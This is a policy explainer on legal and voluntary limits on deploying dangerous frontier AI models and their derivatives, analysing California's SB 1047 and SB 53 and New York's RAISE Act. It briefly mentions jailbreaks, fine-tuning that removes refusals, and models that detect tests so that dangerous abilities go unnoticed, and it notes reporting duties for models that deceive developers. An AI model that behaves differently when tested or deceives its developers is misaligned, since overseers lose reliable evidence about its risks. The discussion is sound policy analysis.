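# Restricting the deployment of dangerous AI models and their derivatives

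## What it means to restrict a model's deployment

Companies that build advanced AI models have mostly decided for themselves when to release them and to whom. In recent years, lawmakers and officials in the United States and the European Union have tried to limit that freedom for models that could help someone cause serious harm, and some developers have voluntarily held models back. These restrictions apply to deployment, which means making a model available for others to use, either as an online service or as a download. A company barred from selling a dangerous model or offering it to the public may still train it, study it and, in many cases, use it in-house. Several of the restrictions also cover derivatives, which are models and products that people build from an existing model.

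### Frontier models and dual use

Most of these rules target frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their day. They can write, program and carry out long tasks on a computer. A model stores what it has learned in its weights, the numbers that set how strongly the units of its neural network act on one another. In the first stage of training, the developer runs an enormous amount of text and other data through the network and adjusts the weights when the network makes mistakes. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a research survey by more than 100 experts, that this stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Later training teaches the model to follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests.

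A dual-use model has valuable civilian uses but could also help someone cause serious harm, for example with weapons or cyberattacks. Often the same skill serves both purposes. Suppose a model reads the code of a hospital's record system and finds a security flaw. The hospital's engineers can use that finding to fix the flaw, but a criminal can use it to break in. Bengio and colleagues cite Big Sleep, a Google system that searches for unknown flaws and reportedly foiled an attack in 2025, and they warn that similar tools may also help attackers. Training the skill out of a model would take it away from defenders too. Developers can instead keep the skill and add safeguards, such as trained refusals, filters and checks on who is asking. Users then look for jailbreaks, which are ways to get the help that the safeguards should block.

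The phrase "dual-use foundation model" comes from *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023), which President Biden signed in October 2023. The order's definition covers broadly trained models that have at least tens of billions of parameters and that perform well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. It applies even to models that come with safeguards. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025 (The White House, *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions*, 2025).

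Lawmakers who want to single out frontier models need a test they can apply before anyone knows what a model can do. They usually choose the amount of computation used in training, measured in FLOP. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, such as multiplying two numbers. The 2023 order required reports on models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. A chip that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second would need more than 3,000 years to do that many, and 100,000 such chips at full speed would need about twelve days. The EU's AI Act sets a lower threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, above which the law presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) says the measure is practical because developers can estimate it before the model exists and the firms that run the data centres may be able to check it. But better algorithms produce more capable models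 from the same amount of computation, and the measure doesn't account for how widely people will use the model.

The first of those weaknesses now matters a good deal. In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of the developer Anthropic, disclosed that most of the company's 2026 models took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, including some that set new performance benchmarks, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). A rule with its only threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP would not have covered those models. Kaplan's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) considers another measure, pretraining loss, which records how well a model compresses text after the first stage of training and so leaves out whatever later training adds. Radar Digital reports that three successive Claude Sonnet models had nearly the same loss but scored 130,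 133 and 140 on Anthropic's own index of abilities. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* would use training computation, if at all, as a simple first filter to find the developers who deserve a closer look, and it seems suited to little more than that.

### Four ways of release

A finished model can reach users in four ways, and what the developer can still take back afterwards shrinks from one to the next.

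Internal deployment is a developer's use of a model inside its own company. Nearly everything at this stage is reversible, because the developer can retrain the model, limit what staff do with it or delete it. A rule about commercial or public use may not cover internal deployment at all, and outsiders know little about it, which Bengio and colleagues count as a gap in the evidence. The developer's control depends on keeping the weights secret. Bengio and colleagues found no confirmed public case of stolen weights up to December 2025, though they cite research suggesting that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most capable attackers.

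With trusted access, the developer releases the model only to vetted users, often under conditions. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes a design in which the developer runs two versions of a model, one with a dangerous ability and one without. When a request calls for that ability, a software layer gives access to the full version only if the user has passed a review. A cruder method is to close the whole model to everyone outside a small group, which withholds its harmless abilities too. In either case, the developer can close an account or tighten the conditions later, but users will still know what they have already learned from the model, such as a list of software flaws.

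Anyone who signs up can use a public service, either through a website or through an API, which lets other companies' programs send requests to the model. The developer controls the servers that hold the weights, so it can still add a filter, swap in a corrected version, block a user or shut the service down. But a shutdown disrupts every customer whose product runs on the model, and answers the model has already given remain in circulation.

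An open-weight model is one whose developer has published the weights, so anyone can download, run and modify them. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) describes publication as one-directional, because a developer can release a closed model's weights at any time but cannot recall the copies. The developer also can no longer see what people do with the model, and a correction helps only those who choose to install it. Even so, not everyone can run a published model immediately. Moonshot, a Chinese company, recommends a cluster of at least 64 specialised chips for its large model Kimi K3 (*Who Does Withholding Delay?*, 2026).

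Developers often move a model through these stages in turn. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) recommends doing so deliberately, since a period of limited access lets a developer look for problems and adjust its safeguards before publishing the weights, which is irreversible. A developer can also choose an intermediate arrangement, such as running part of the model on the user's device and the rest on its own server. The time between stages varies widely. OpenAI published the largest weights of GPT-2 264 days after announcing the model, while Moonshot offered Kimi K3 as a hosted service immediately and published its weights eleven days later. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* therefore proposes recording separate dates for announcement, hosted access, publication of weights, and actual use by particular groups. A law that regulates "release" also needs to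 distinguish these steps, because otherwise a developer can comply at one step and cause the harm at another.

### How derivatives arise

The simplest derivative is a copy of the same weights under another name or on another company's servers. Fine-tuning continues the training of an existing model, usually on a much smaller set of examples, which changes its abilities or behaviour. A clinic might fine-tune a model on X-ray reports, while a malicious user might fine-tune the same model to stop refusing harmful requests. Tse and colleagues add that fine-tuning on harmless data can also weaken safeguards by accident. One successful modification can spread widely because others can download the altered model without repeating the work.

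In distillation, a developer collects the answers of a strong "teacher" model and trains a "student" model to imitate them. Bengio and colleagues report that some researchers needed as few as 1,000 such examples to fine-tune a highly capable model, and that the method can spread abilities even from models whose weights are secret. Distillation cannot push the frontier forward by itself because it needs an existing teacher. It still complicates regulation, because the student may have some of the restricted model's abilities but none of its weights.

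Other changes don't alter the weights. Engineers can add software around a model, known as scaffolding, that gives it memory, a web browser and other tools and lets it pursue a long task with little supervision. Ansari (2026) argues in *Beyond Training* that scaffolding can turn a model of modest ability into a powerful agent. Using more computation when the model runs has a similar effect. In Ansari's illustration, an ability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP of training in a model that answers in a single pass might take only 10²⁴ in one that makes many attempts or reasons at length. A company that offers a model to customers can also make the product more dangerous by changing its safeguards, for example by removing a filter.

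If a law banned the release of one model by name, its developer could train it for a few more hours and publish the result under a new name. A business with access to the model could wrap it in new software and sell that. Thresholds have similar loopholes. Pistillo and Villalobos, whose work Ansari summarises, list four ways to reach frontier abilities while staying under a limit on training computation: fine-tuning a smaller existing model, reusing parts of existing models, expanding a model, and using more computation when the model is run.

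A definition can also be too broad. If every modified copy carried the duties of the original, a student who fine-tuned an open-weight model to write Welsh verse would have the obligations of a frontier developer. Legislators can limit the definition, for example to copies modified with more than a certain amount of computation, or to changes that make the harm in question possible, and each law sets the limit differently. The drafters of the 2023 executive order instead used the words "easily modified" to classify the original model by what others could readily turn it into. This covers models that become dangerous only after modification, but leaves open who should be responsible for the modified version. Bengio and colleagues regard that question as unsettled for open-weight models.

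### Forms of restriction

A government or company can try to keep a dangerous model from the public in several ways, which differ in how much they forbid and when.

| Form | How it works | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Standing ban with a risk standard | A law forbids the release of any model that poses more than a stated degree of risk | California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024 |
| Licensing | The developer may not release a model until an authority approves it | Proposals now before the US Congress |
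| Order against a particular model | An official restricts one model, which the order identifies | The US export-control order of June 2026 against Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| Duty to disclose | The developer may release the model but has to publish or report safety information | California's SB 53 |
| Developer's own policy | The company limits access without a legal duty to do so | Anthropic's restriction of Claude Mythos in 2026 |

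Under a standing ban, the developer decides whether its model is allowed, and is held responsible later if it released one that wasn't. Under licensing, an authority must approve a model before release, so a slow authority delays harmless models along with dangerous ones. Officials can issue an order against a particular model quickly, and can base it on evidence that nobody had when the legislature wrote its general rules, but they have to act again to restrict the next model. Disclosure requirements give officials, customers and courts information they can act on, but don't prevent a release by themselves.

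Developers' own policies mostly rely on tests. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which set capability thresholds that trigger stronger security and deployment controls. The paper argues that these frameworks, like the laws based on computation, specify what developers must do but hardly address who may obtain a dangerous capability. A company can also rewrite its own policy, but not a statute.

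Some arrangements don't fit neatly into any of the rows. The EU's AI Act combines conditions for entering the market with a power to recall a model. In the United States, Executive Order 14409 of 2026 expands voluntary government oversight of advanced models but does not require licensing, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

### Five questions for every restriction

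A restriction's effect depends less on what it is called than on who decides to impose it, what triggers it, what evidence the decision rests on, how far it extends to derivatives, and how the authorities or the developer enforce it.

The developer, an agency, a minister or a court may decide whether to restrict a model's deployment. Developers know their models best, but they stand to earn money from releasing them. Officials lack that incentive, though they often depend on the developer for information.

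Whether a rule applies to a model can depend on the computation used to train it, a specific ability it has, or the harm that could follow. Critical harm is the level of damage at which a rule applies, and each law sets its own threshold in deaths, injuries or money. Some laws use the term "catastrophic risk" instead. A standard of unreasonable risk has no numerical threshold and forbids any risk greater than a careful developer would accept. This standard adapts well to new dangers, but developers have to guess how a court will apply it.

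Evidence usually means a pre-release assessment, which tests the model's dangerous abilities and its safeguards. The results are often inconclusive. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies could not rule out that new models would help novices develop biological weapons, and released them with additional safeguards. The burden of proof matters a great deal in such cases, because a law requiring proof of safety could have stopped those releases, while one requiring proof of danger could have let the companies release the models without the safeguards. The tests have also become less reliable, because models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so a dangerous ability may go unnoticed.

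A rule on derivatives can bind the original developer, whoever modifies the model, or both. This choice matters most for models whose weights are public, because the original developer may never learn that a modified version exists.

Enforcement can mean fines, court orders, withdrawal from the market or, for a company's own policy, closed accounts. Legal penalties work best against a firm with offices and customers in the country concerned, and poorly against an anonymous person who uploads an altered copy of a model. Authorities also have to detect violations. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) compared computation thresholds in three jurisdictions and found that all three relied on developers' self-reported figures. None had an independent technical way to check those figures, or to detect a developer who had stayed under the threshold through distillation or fine-tuning.

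## California's SB 1047 (2024): a ban on releasing models and derivatives that pose unreasonable risk

In 2024 the California legislature passed SB 1047, which included a standing ban on releasing dangerous frontier models, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. State Senator Scott Wiener had introduced the bill in February. The Assembly approved it 48 to 16 on 28 August and the Senate 30 to 9 the next day, according to the wiki entry *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. Legislators have since borrowed from it. New York's RAISE Act, as first passed, contained a similar ban, while California's SB 53 kept the published safety plans but left out the ban.

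Supporters wanted to make the developers' own promises binding. The sponsors' *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?* noted that many leading developers already tested their models for dangerous abilities and had made voluntary commitments to the White House. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) opened its analysis of the June draft with a letter in which current and former employees of frontier AI companies warned of dangers as severe as human extinction. When OpenAI came out against the bill in August, Wiener replied that the company's letter did not criticise a single provision (*Senator Wiener Responds to OpenAI Opposition to SB 1047*, 2024).

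### What the bill prohibited

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) has one central rule. A developer may not make a covered model or covered model derivative available for commercial, public or "foreseeably public" use if there is an unreasonable risk that it will cause or materially enable a critical harm. If that risk exists, the developer also may not use the model, except to train it, reasonably evaluate it or comply with state or federal law.

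That last part covers internal deployment. Suppose a company used an unreleased model to write code for its other products. This is neither training nor evaluation, so the company would have broken the law if the model posed an unreasonable risk. The law firm Foley & Lardner (2024) found no mention of private use in the July draft and could not tell how the ban would affect companies using models in-house. The final wording made clear that the ban applied to them.

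No official had to approve a release. The developer judged the risk for itself, and the state could challenge that judgement in court.

### Covered models and critical harm

Until 2027, a covered model was one whose training both used more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million. The developer calculated the cost from the average market price of cloud computing at the start of training. Anyone who fine-tuned a covered model using at least 3×10²⁵ operations, at a cost above $10 million, created a new covered model. From January 2027, the state's Government Operations Agency could change the operation thresholds with the approval of a new nine-member Board of Frontier Models. It could not change the dollar amounts, which would be adjusted only for inflation.

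The bill counted four kinds of event as critical harm:

- the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon that results in mass casualties
- cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that cause mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage, if the model carries them out or gives precise instructions for them
- conduct by a model with limited human oversight that causes mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage, and that would be a serious crime if a person did it
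- other grave harms to public safety and security of comparable severity

The legislature put no number on "mass casualties", and the last item leaves a court some room for interpretation. The exclusions narrowed the definition further. Harm did not count if it came from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere. Nathan Calvin, then a lawyer at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors, explains the choice of an ordinary person in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*. The bill would still cover a model that pieced together obscure virology papers into a plan for a weapon, because only an expert could have done that without the model.

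Harm also counted only if the developer's own creation, storage, use or release of the model had caused or materially enabled it. According to the sponsors' *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, judges would often ask whether the attacker could have done the same thing anyway.

### Derivatives, and who answers for them

The bill listed four kinds of covered model derivative: unmodified copies; copies modified after training by means other than fine-tuning, such as by removing safeguards or adding tools; copies combined with other software; and copies fine-tuned using no more than 3×10²⁵ operations, at a cost of more than $10 million.

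Suppose computing power costs $1 per 10¹⁸ operations. A developer called Alder spends $200 million to train a model with 2×10²⁶ operations, then publishes the weights. Two companies, Birch and Cedar, download the model and fine-tune it.

| Company | Operations used in fine-tuning | Cost | Status of the result | Who has the developer's duties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birch | 2×10²⁵ | $20 million | Derivative of Alder's model | Alder |
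| Cedar | 4×10²⁵ | $40 million | New covered model | Cedar |

Birch has spent $20 million but has no duties under the bill, because it stayed below the limit on computing operations. Suppose criminals use Birch's version to attack a power grid and cause $600 million of damage. The state would examine Alder's conduct, because Alder had to take reasonable care before release to put in place safeguards to stop both the model and its derivatives from enabling such an attack. A court would ask whether Alder had tested how its model behaved after this sort of fine-tuning, and whether the attackers needed Alder's model at all. Alder could not have used its licence to shift liability to Birch, because the bill made such clauses void. Birch could still face an ordinary negligence suit, which the bill left untouched.

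Cedar, by contrast, has become a developer. It must write its own safety protocol and run its own tests, and the ban applies to it directly. The blogger thezvi, in *Guide to SB 1047*, reads the bill as making such a model Cedar's responsibility and no longer Alder's. That is broadly right, but Alder's protocol still had to address the possibility that someone would use its model to create another dangerous covered model, so Alder had to consider companies like Cedar when deciding whether to publish.

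If Birch had spent only $1 million, its version would not have been on the list, because the clause on fine-tuned copies sets a minimum cost of $10 million. The sponsors plainly did not intend this exclusion. Their summary describes a derivative as a copy or modified version of a covered model, and thezvi assigns every cheaper fine-tune to the original developer. Lawyers also misread the clause. Inside Global Tech reported that fine-tuned derivatives needed at least 3×10²⁵ operations, but the bill set that number as their upper limit. A court could probably still have applied the bill to Alder. Most products combine a model with other software, which made them derivatives under another part of the definition, and Alder's release of the original might itself have enabled the harm.

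Falling prices would have opened a second gap. If computing power cost a fifth as much, Cedar's job would cost $8 million, which is too little to create a new covered model, but it would still use too much computing power to count as a fine-tuned derivative. This was careless drafting for a bill whose opponents worried most about derivatives.

### The developer's duties in order

Before training began, the developer had to secure the model against theft and tampering and be able to shut it down. It also had to write a safety and security protocol describing how it would test the model and its derivatives for unreasonable risk, how those tests allowed for later modification, and under what conditions it would order a shutdown. The protocol's requirements had to be specific enough for an outsider to check whether the developer had followed them. The developer then had to publish the protocol,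 redacted to protect public safety, trade secrets and other confidential information, and send the redacted copy to the Attorney General, who could demand the full one.

The shutdown duty covered training and every copy of the model under the developer's control. The sponsors' summary confirms that the duty did not extend to copies of published weights on other people's machines.

Before using the model for real work or releasing it, the developer had to assess whether it was reasonably capable of causing or enabling a critical harm, and record the tests in enough detail for others to repeat them. The developer also had to take reasonable care to install safeguards and to make the model's actions traceable. A model that could help build a weapon could still be lawfully released if the safeguards reduced the risk to a reasonable level.

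After release, the developer had to review its procedures every year. From 2026, it also had to hire an independent auditor each year and publish a redacted version of the auditor's report. A senior officer had to sign a yearly statement of compliance. The developer had to report any safety incident, such as the theft of a model's weights, to the Attorney General within 72 hours.

The bill also imposed duties on operators of computing clusters that could perform at least 10²⁰ operations a second and had fast enough internal connections. When a customer used enough capacity to train a covered model, the operator had to record who the customer was and how it paid, assess whether it meant to train such a model, and be able to cut it off. These checks could have identified a developer that had never declared itself. According to the sponsors' summary, however, operators had to give the Attorney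 General records of their checks but not the customer records, which would have made the checks less useful for finding such developers.

### Penalties, and action before any harm

Only the Attorney General could sue under the bill's enforcement section. The main penalty for a first violation was up to 10 percent of the market price of the computing power used to train the model. The cap rose to 30 percent for later violations. Alder, with its $200 million model, would face at most $20 million for a first violation and $60 million for a later one. For a developer with a $100 million model, the bottom of the range, the limits were $10 million and $30 million.

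These sums are small next to the $500 million of damage that could count as a critical harm. The greater threat was damages, including punitive damages, which the Attorney General could also seek and the bill did not cap. Cluster operators faced much lighter penalties of up to $50,000 for a first violation and $100,000 for later ones, capped at $10 million for related violations.

The percentage penalty would have applied only if the violation caused death, injury, theft or damage to property, or posed an imminent risk or threat to public safety. Skipping tests would not by itself have triggered it. Calvin lists this limit among the August amendments, which responded to complaints about premature enforcement.

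The state could act earlier by seeking the penalty once a violation created an imminent risk, or by asking a court for an injunction, an order to change or stop what the developer was doing. The bill did not require actual harm for an injunction. But under existing California law, a court grants one only against a wrongful act that threatens irreparable injury, a standard Calvin describes as high but reachable.

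The Attorney General would also have needed to know about the danger in time. The office would have received the developer's redacted protocol before training, but the outcome of the risk assessment only in the statement of compliance, which could be submitted up to 30 days after the model's first use or release. That is too late for an open-weight model. An early warning would most likely have come from an employee, and the bill would have protected staff who reported an unreasonable risk to the state, even if their employer had broken no law.

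### Should the rules apply to models or to uses?

Andrew Ng, a machine-learning researcher and entrepreneur, argued in TIME that legislators should regulate applications of AI rather than the technology itself. He compared AI to the electric motor, another general-purpose technology, which can go into a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb, and argued that AI's benefits and harms come almost entirely from what people build with it. The California Chamber of Commerce made a similar comparison in its *Floor Alert* (2024), asking legislators to imagine a law that made engine designers guarantee that nobody would ever build a dangerous product around their engine. The law professor Mark Lemley said in Stanford Law School's *Is a "Rogue AI" Catastrophe Coming?* that applying the bill's safeguards to an AI designed to write poetry was overkill.

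One reply is that a general-purpose model can be dangerous because of its underlying abilities, and not only because of how it is deployed, a distinction made in *Catastrophic Liability* (2025). A model that can guide a novice through growing a pathogen provides the knowledge the novice lacked, whereas a motor gives a bomb-maker no new knowledge. Building a biological weapon is already a crime, so a further rule on how models are used would do little to deter someone prepared to commit mass murder. The model's developer is easier to find and can act before the harm occurs.

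Lemley's example is a weaker objection to the bill's final text than it seems. A program that only writes poems would be unlikely to cost $100 million to train, and a general model that also writes poems keeps its other abilities whatever the customer asks for. Ng's argument is stronger for the more common harms of AI, such as those from a biased hiring tool or an unreliable medical device. The danger in those cases does depend on where the AI is used, but SB 1047 did not address them and was never meant to.

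### Can a developer foresee what others will do?

The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, who co-directs Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, objected in *Fortune* that developers, especially budding coders, cannot "predict every possible use of their model". Marcus replied in an open letter, *Dear Fei-Fei*, that her objection did not match what the bill required. The bill imposed no developer duties on anyone below its thresholds, which excluded budding coders.

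In a better example, the Chamber of Commerce described a third party fine-tuning a model on data about chemical or biological weapons that the original developer had deliberately left out. It said the bill would then hold the developer liable for any potential harm, regardless of what others had done in between. That overstates the developer's liability, because the bill required reasonable care, not a guarantee, and the developer's conduct had to have caused or materially enabled the harm. Calvin notes that the original developer would not be responsible if a criminal could just as easily have made a dangerous model from scratch.

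Still, the Chamber had identified a real burden on developers. A developer can expect someone to try fine-tuning its model on weapons data, even if it cannot know who. SB 1047 required the developer to test what such modifications could do. If the tests showed that a little extra training turned the model into a competent weapons adviser, and that no safeguard would survive that training, the developer could hardly claim later to have been surprised. The bill did not specify how many modifications a developer had to try or how much effort it had to spend on each.

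### Is "unreasonable risk" too vague?

The Chamber asked whether it could ever be reasonable to release a model if the developer could not rule out a catastrophe. Chamber of Progress' *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA* quotes the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, calling the enforcement regime "chillingly vague". IAPP's *California awaits fate of legislature-approved AI safety bill* reports that Mozilla and two groups that publish open models, Hugging Face and EleutherAI, also complained in a letter to Wiener about vague definitions.

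Defenders answered that courts apply this sort of standard all the time. Lawfare explains that under negligence law, companies, including AI developers, already owe a general duty of reasonable care to everyone their activities foreseeably put at risk. The bill listed four factors for courts to consider: the quality of the developer's protocol, whether the developer had followed it, how it compared with those of developers of similarly powerful models, and how rigorously the developer had investigated the risks. Developers might well have liked the alternatives less. As thezvi points out, the state could have prescribed every test itself, or held developers liable for any harm, however careful they had been.

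The defence works better for damages than for the ban. A negligence case usually starts from an accident that has already happened, and the court can ask what a careful person would have done differently. A developer deciding on a release has to estimate the chance of an event that may have no precedent, then guess how high a chance a judge would tolerate. Comparison with other developers helps only a little because there are so few of them, and it may lead them all to be equally lax. The sponsors' summary defines unreasonable risk circularly, as "a risk that a reasonable person would not find reasonable".

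The existing duty of care does not make a statute unnecessary. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ketan Ramakrishnan argues that courts need to widen the duty to cover certain economic and emotional injuries from general-purpose models. In an extract on The ALI Adviser, Ramakrishnan also calls liability inadequate for governing frontier AI, partly because society depends on developers to discover the risks. Ramakrishnan wants government bodies or neutral experts to investigate models and reduce their risks in advance. SB 1047 moved in that direction by requiring tests and audits, but it left each release decision to the developer.

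Some complaints about the bill's vagueness misread its text. The Chamber warned that critical harm included automated phishing campaigns, but a campaign would have counted only if it caused mass casualties, $500 million of damage or something comparably grave.

### Would open releases have stopped?

Opponents in the open-source community feared that no large developer would publish weights again. The *Open Letter* asking Newsom for a veto said the bill would stifle open-source AI development and discourage investment and small business. According to CalChamber's *'Godmother of AI' Warns SB 1047 AI Bill Restricts Innovation*, Li made much the same argument and expected the damage to spread well beyond California.

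The sponsors replied that a developer could publish any covered model once it had run the safety tests and reasonably concluded that the risk was acceptable. The drafters had also made concessions to open releases. The shutdown duty covered only the developer's own copies. Someone who fine-tuned a published model counted as a developer only if they used the full threshold amount of computation themselves, and earlier work on the same weights did not count. Most small firms and academics who build on open models would have had no obligations.

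The fear had more substance for the largest developers. Filters and account checks can lower the risk of a hosted model but not of published weights, so the same model might be lawful as a hosted service and unlawful as a download. thezvi accepts this consequence, arguing that if the rule held back open models in particular, it would be because they were more dangerous. That argument is reasonable, but much depends on how dangerous modified open models are, and the two camps disagreed about that in 2024. SB 1047 would not have banned open releases outright, but it would probably have stopped some at the frontier, as intended.

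### The veto

In his veto message, Newsom (2024) gave three main reasons. First, the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public "a false sense of security" because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. Second, it applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large model, regardless of whether the system worked in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data. Third, he argued that the state should base its rules on evidence about how AI systems and their abilities were developing.

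Newsom agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and said that a California-only approach might well be warranted. OpenAI, by contrast, had wanted to leave regulation to the federal government.

Newsom's point about size has held up, though he was thinking of small specialised models. SB 1047 would also have missed the large general-purpose models that, as Kaplan disclosed, Anthropic trained below the threshold in 2026. The state could not easily have fixed this. The agency could have lowered the number of operations, but only a new law could have changed the $100 million minimum. At the price in the example above, a model trained with 5×10²⁵ operations costs $50 million, so it would not have been covered however low the agency set its threshold. The drafters had fixed the dollar amounts to reassure small companies, but doing so would have excluded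 many of today's frontier models.

This is an odd argument for a veto, though, because the legislature could have added any dangerous models the bill missed. TechRepublic's *California Governor Vetoes Proposed AI Safety Bill* reports Wiener's complaint that the governor faulted the bill both for not going far enough and for going too far.

Newsom's objection about deployment settings does not address the bill's reasoning. A model that can help someone make a nerve agent is dangerous whether its customers are hospitals or greeting-card companies, because a person who misuses it will not declare a high-risk use. Newsom's criteria suit problems of discrimination, privacy and unsafe automated decisions, which SB 1047 did not cover. The bill's duties did apply to a large model even if people mostly used it for trivial things, but the developer would have tested the model as a whole, not each function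 separately.

The call for evidence was fair in 2024, when nobody could reliably tell how much a model raised the risk of a catastrophe. But the bill would have produced some of that evidence by requiring developers to record their tests and submit to audits. It would also have required the agency to revise the computation thresholds every year. Newsom did not mention these provisions, discuss the ban itself, or say how much risk should prevent a release.

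Newsom instead announced that a group of experts, including Li, would help the state develop what he called workable guardrails. The group's work became *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which influenced the bill Wiener introduced the following year.

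## New York's RAISE Act and California's SB 53: from a release ban to disclosure

Less than nine months after Newsom's veto, New York's legislature passed a release ban of its own. The Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, passed the state Senate almost unanimously on 12 June 2025, according to IAPP. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December on the understanding that legislators would rewrite it. The rewritten law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, drops the ban and instead follows California's SB 53, a September 2025 law that requires large developers to publish their own safety rules and follow them.

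### The ban New York passed

The central clause of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) barred a large developer from deploying a frontier model "if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Another clause required the developer to add safeguards against that risk before deployment. As in California's SB 1047, the developer judged the risk for itself, and the state attorney general could sue for penalties or ask a court for an injunction. The New York bill was much shorter than SB 1047, though, and did not list factors for judges to consider when deciding whether a risk was unreasonable.

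The ban covered internal deployment because the bill defined "deploy" to include using a model as well as offering it to others. Like SB 1047, it exempted training, evaluation and compliance with the law.

New York's definition of critical harm required at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion of damage. The harm had to come from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from a model that acted with no meaningful human intervention and did something that would be a serious crime if a person did it. The definition therefore excluded an attack in which a hacker broke into a power company with a model's advice, however great the damage. SB 1047 would have covered that attack if the model gave precise instructions. If another person inflicted the harm, New York held the developer responsible only if its own conduct was a substantial factor, the person's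 act was a foreseeable and probable consequence, and better design or security could reasonably have prevented it.

The bill had no general category of derivatives, but it covered distillation. A model distilled from a frontier model counted as a frontier model itself if its computing cost more than $5 million. Other models had to exceed both 10²⁶ operations and $100 million in computing costs. The lower threshold makes sense because distillation takes far less computation than training from scratch.

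The duties, however, applied only to large developers, meaning those that had spent more than $100 million in total on training frontier models. Suppose Alder, the developer with the $200 million model, distils it into a smaller one for $8 million. Alder is a large developer, so it may not release the small model if the risk is unreasonable. Suppose a start-up called Elm then collects answers from Alder's model and distils a similar one for the same price. Elm's model is also a frontier model, but Elm has no duties because it has spent only $8 million. The clause would have stopped an established company from evading the ban with its own smaller models, but it would have done very little about outsiders who copied its models. It also did not cover a model distilled from another distilled model, because the model being distilled had to meet the full $100 million test itself.

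The bill relied on the original developer to address everything else that people might make from a model. Alder's safety protocol had to describe how Alder would test whether others could modify the model, combine it with other software or use it to create another frontier model in a way that raised the risk. Alder therefore had to consider what Elm might do with the model, but Elm itself had no obligations to the state.

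### A signature with conditions

Hochul signed the bill on 19 December 2025. According to the law firm Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), her approval memo set out concerns and made her signature depend on lawmakers agreeing to amendments in 2026. "On the basis of this agreement, I am pleased to sign this bill," she wrote (quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025).

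New York calls this kind of follow-up a chapter amendment. According to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), the amendment passed its second chamber on 11 March 2026, and Hochul signed it on 27 March. The bill, S8828 (*An Act to amend the general business law*, 2026), repealed the entire original article and replaced it with a new one. The new article omits the release ban, the duty to install safeguards, the clause on distilled models and the attorney general's express power to seek an injunction.

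On paper, New York had a release ban for eight days, which was too short a time to realistically enforce it. The original law was due to take effect 90 days after Hochul signed it, on 19 March 2026, as the law firm Alston & Bird calculated. The amendment that moved the date to 2027 became law only on 27 March. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology laws, lists the original act as in force from 19 March, and Counsel Stack's *Transparency requirements regarding frontier model training and use* reproduces the ban with the same effective date.

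### What the amendment changed

The final RAISE Act is much closer to SB 53 than to the bill that New York's legislators first passed.

| | RAISE Act as passed | RAISE Act as amended | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier model | More than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million of computing, or distilled from such a model for more than $5 million | More than 10²⁶ operations | More than 10²⁶ operations |
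| Who has the main duties | Developers that have spent over $100 million on training frontier models | Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million | Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million |
| Level of harm | 100 or more deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion of damage | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, from one incident | Same as the amended RAISE Act |
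| Before release | Safety protocol, test records and safeguards; no release at unreasonable risk | Published framework and transparency report | Published framework and transparency report |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 72 hours, or 24 if lives are in imminent danger | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million per violation |
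| Who receives reports | Attorney general and the state's homeland security division | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Office of Emergency Services |

Some lawyers' summaries make the rewrite look milder than it was. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes changes to the definition of a large developer, the penalties and the effective date, and says the core transparency requirements are largely intact. That is fair, but it leaves out the removal of the release ban. Wiley lists the computing threshold as an addition, though the passed bill already had it. The firm also treats a model's escape from human control as a catastrophic risk only where it "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". In the statute, that phrase instead limits when developers must report a model for deceiving them.

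The final law sets a lower threshold for deaths and injuries than the passed bill did, but the threshold restricts developers less. The law uses "catastrophic risk" mostly to define what a developer has to write about, whereas the bill used "critical harm" to define which releases were illegal.

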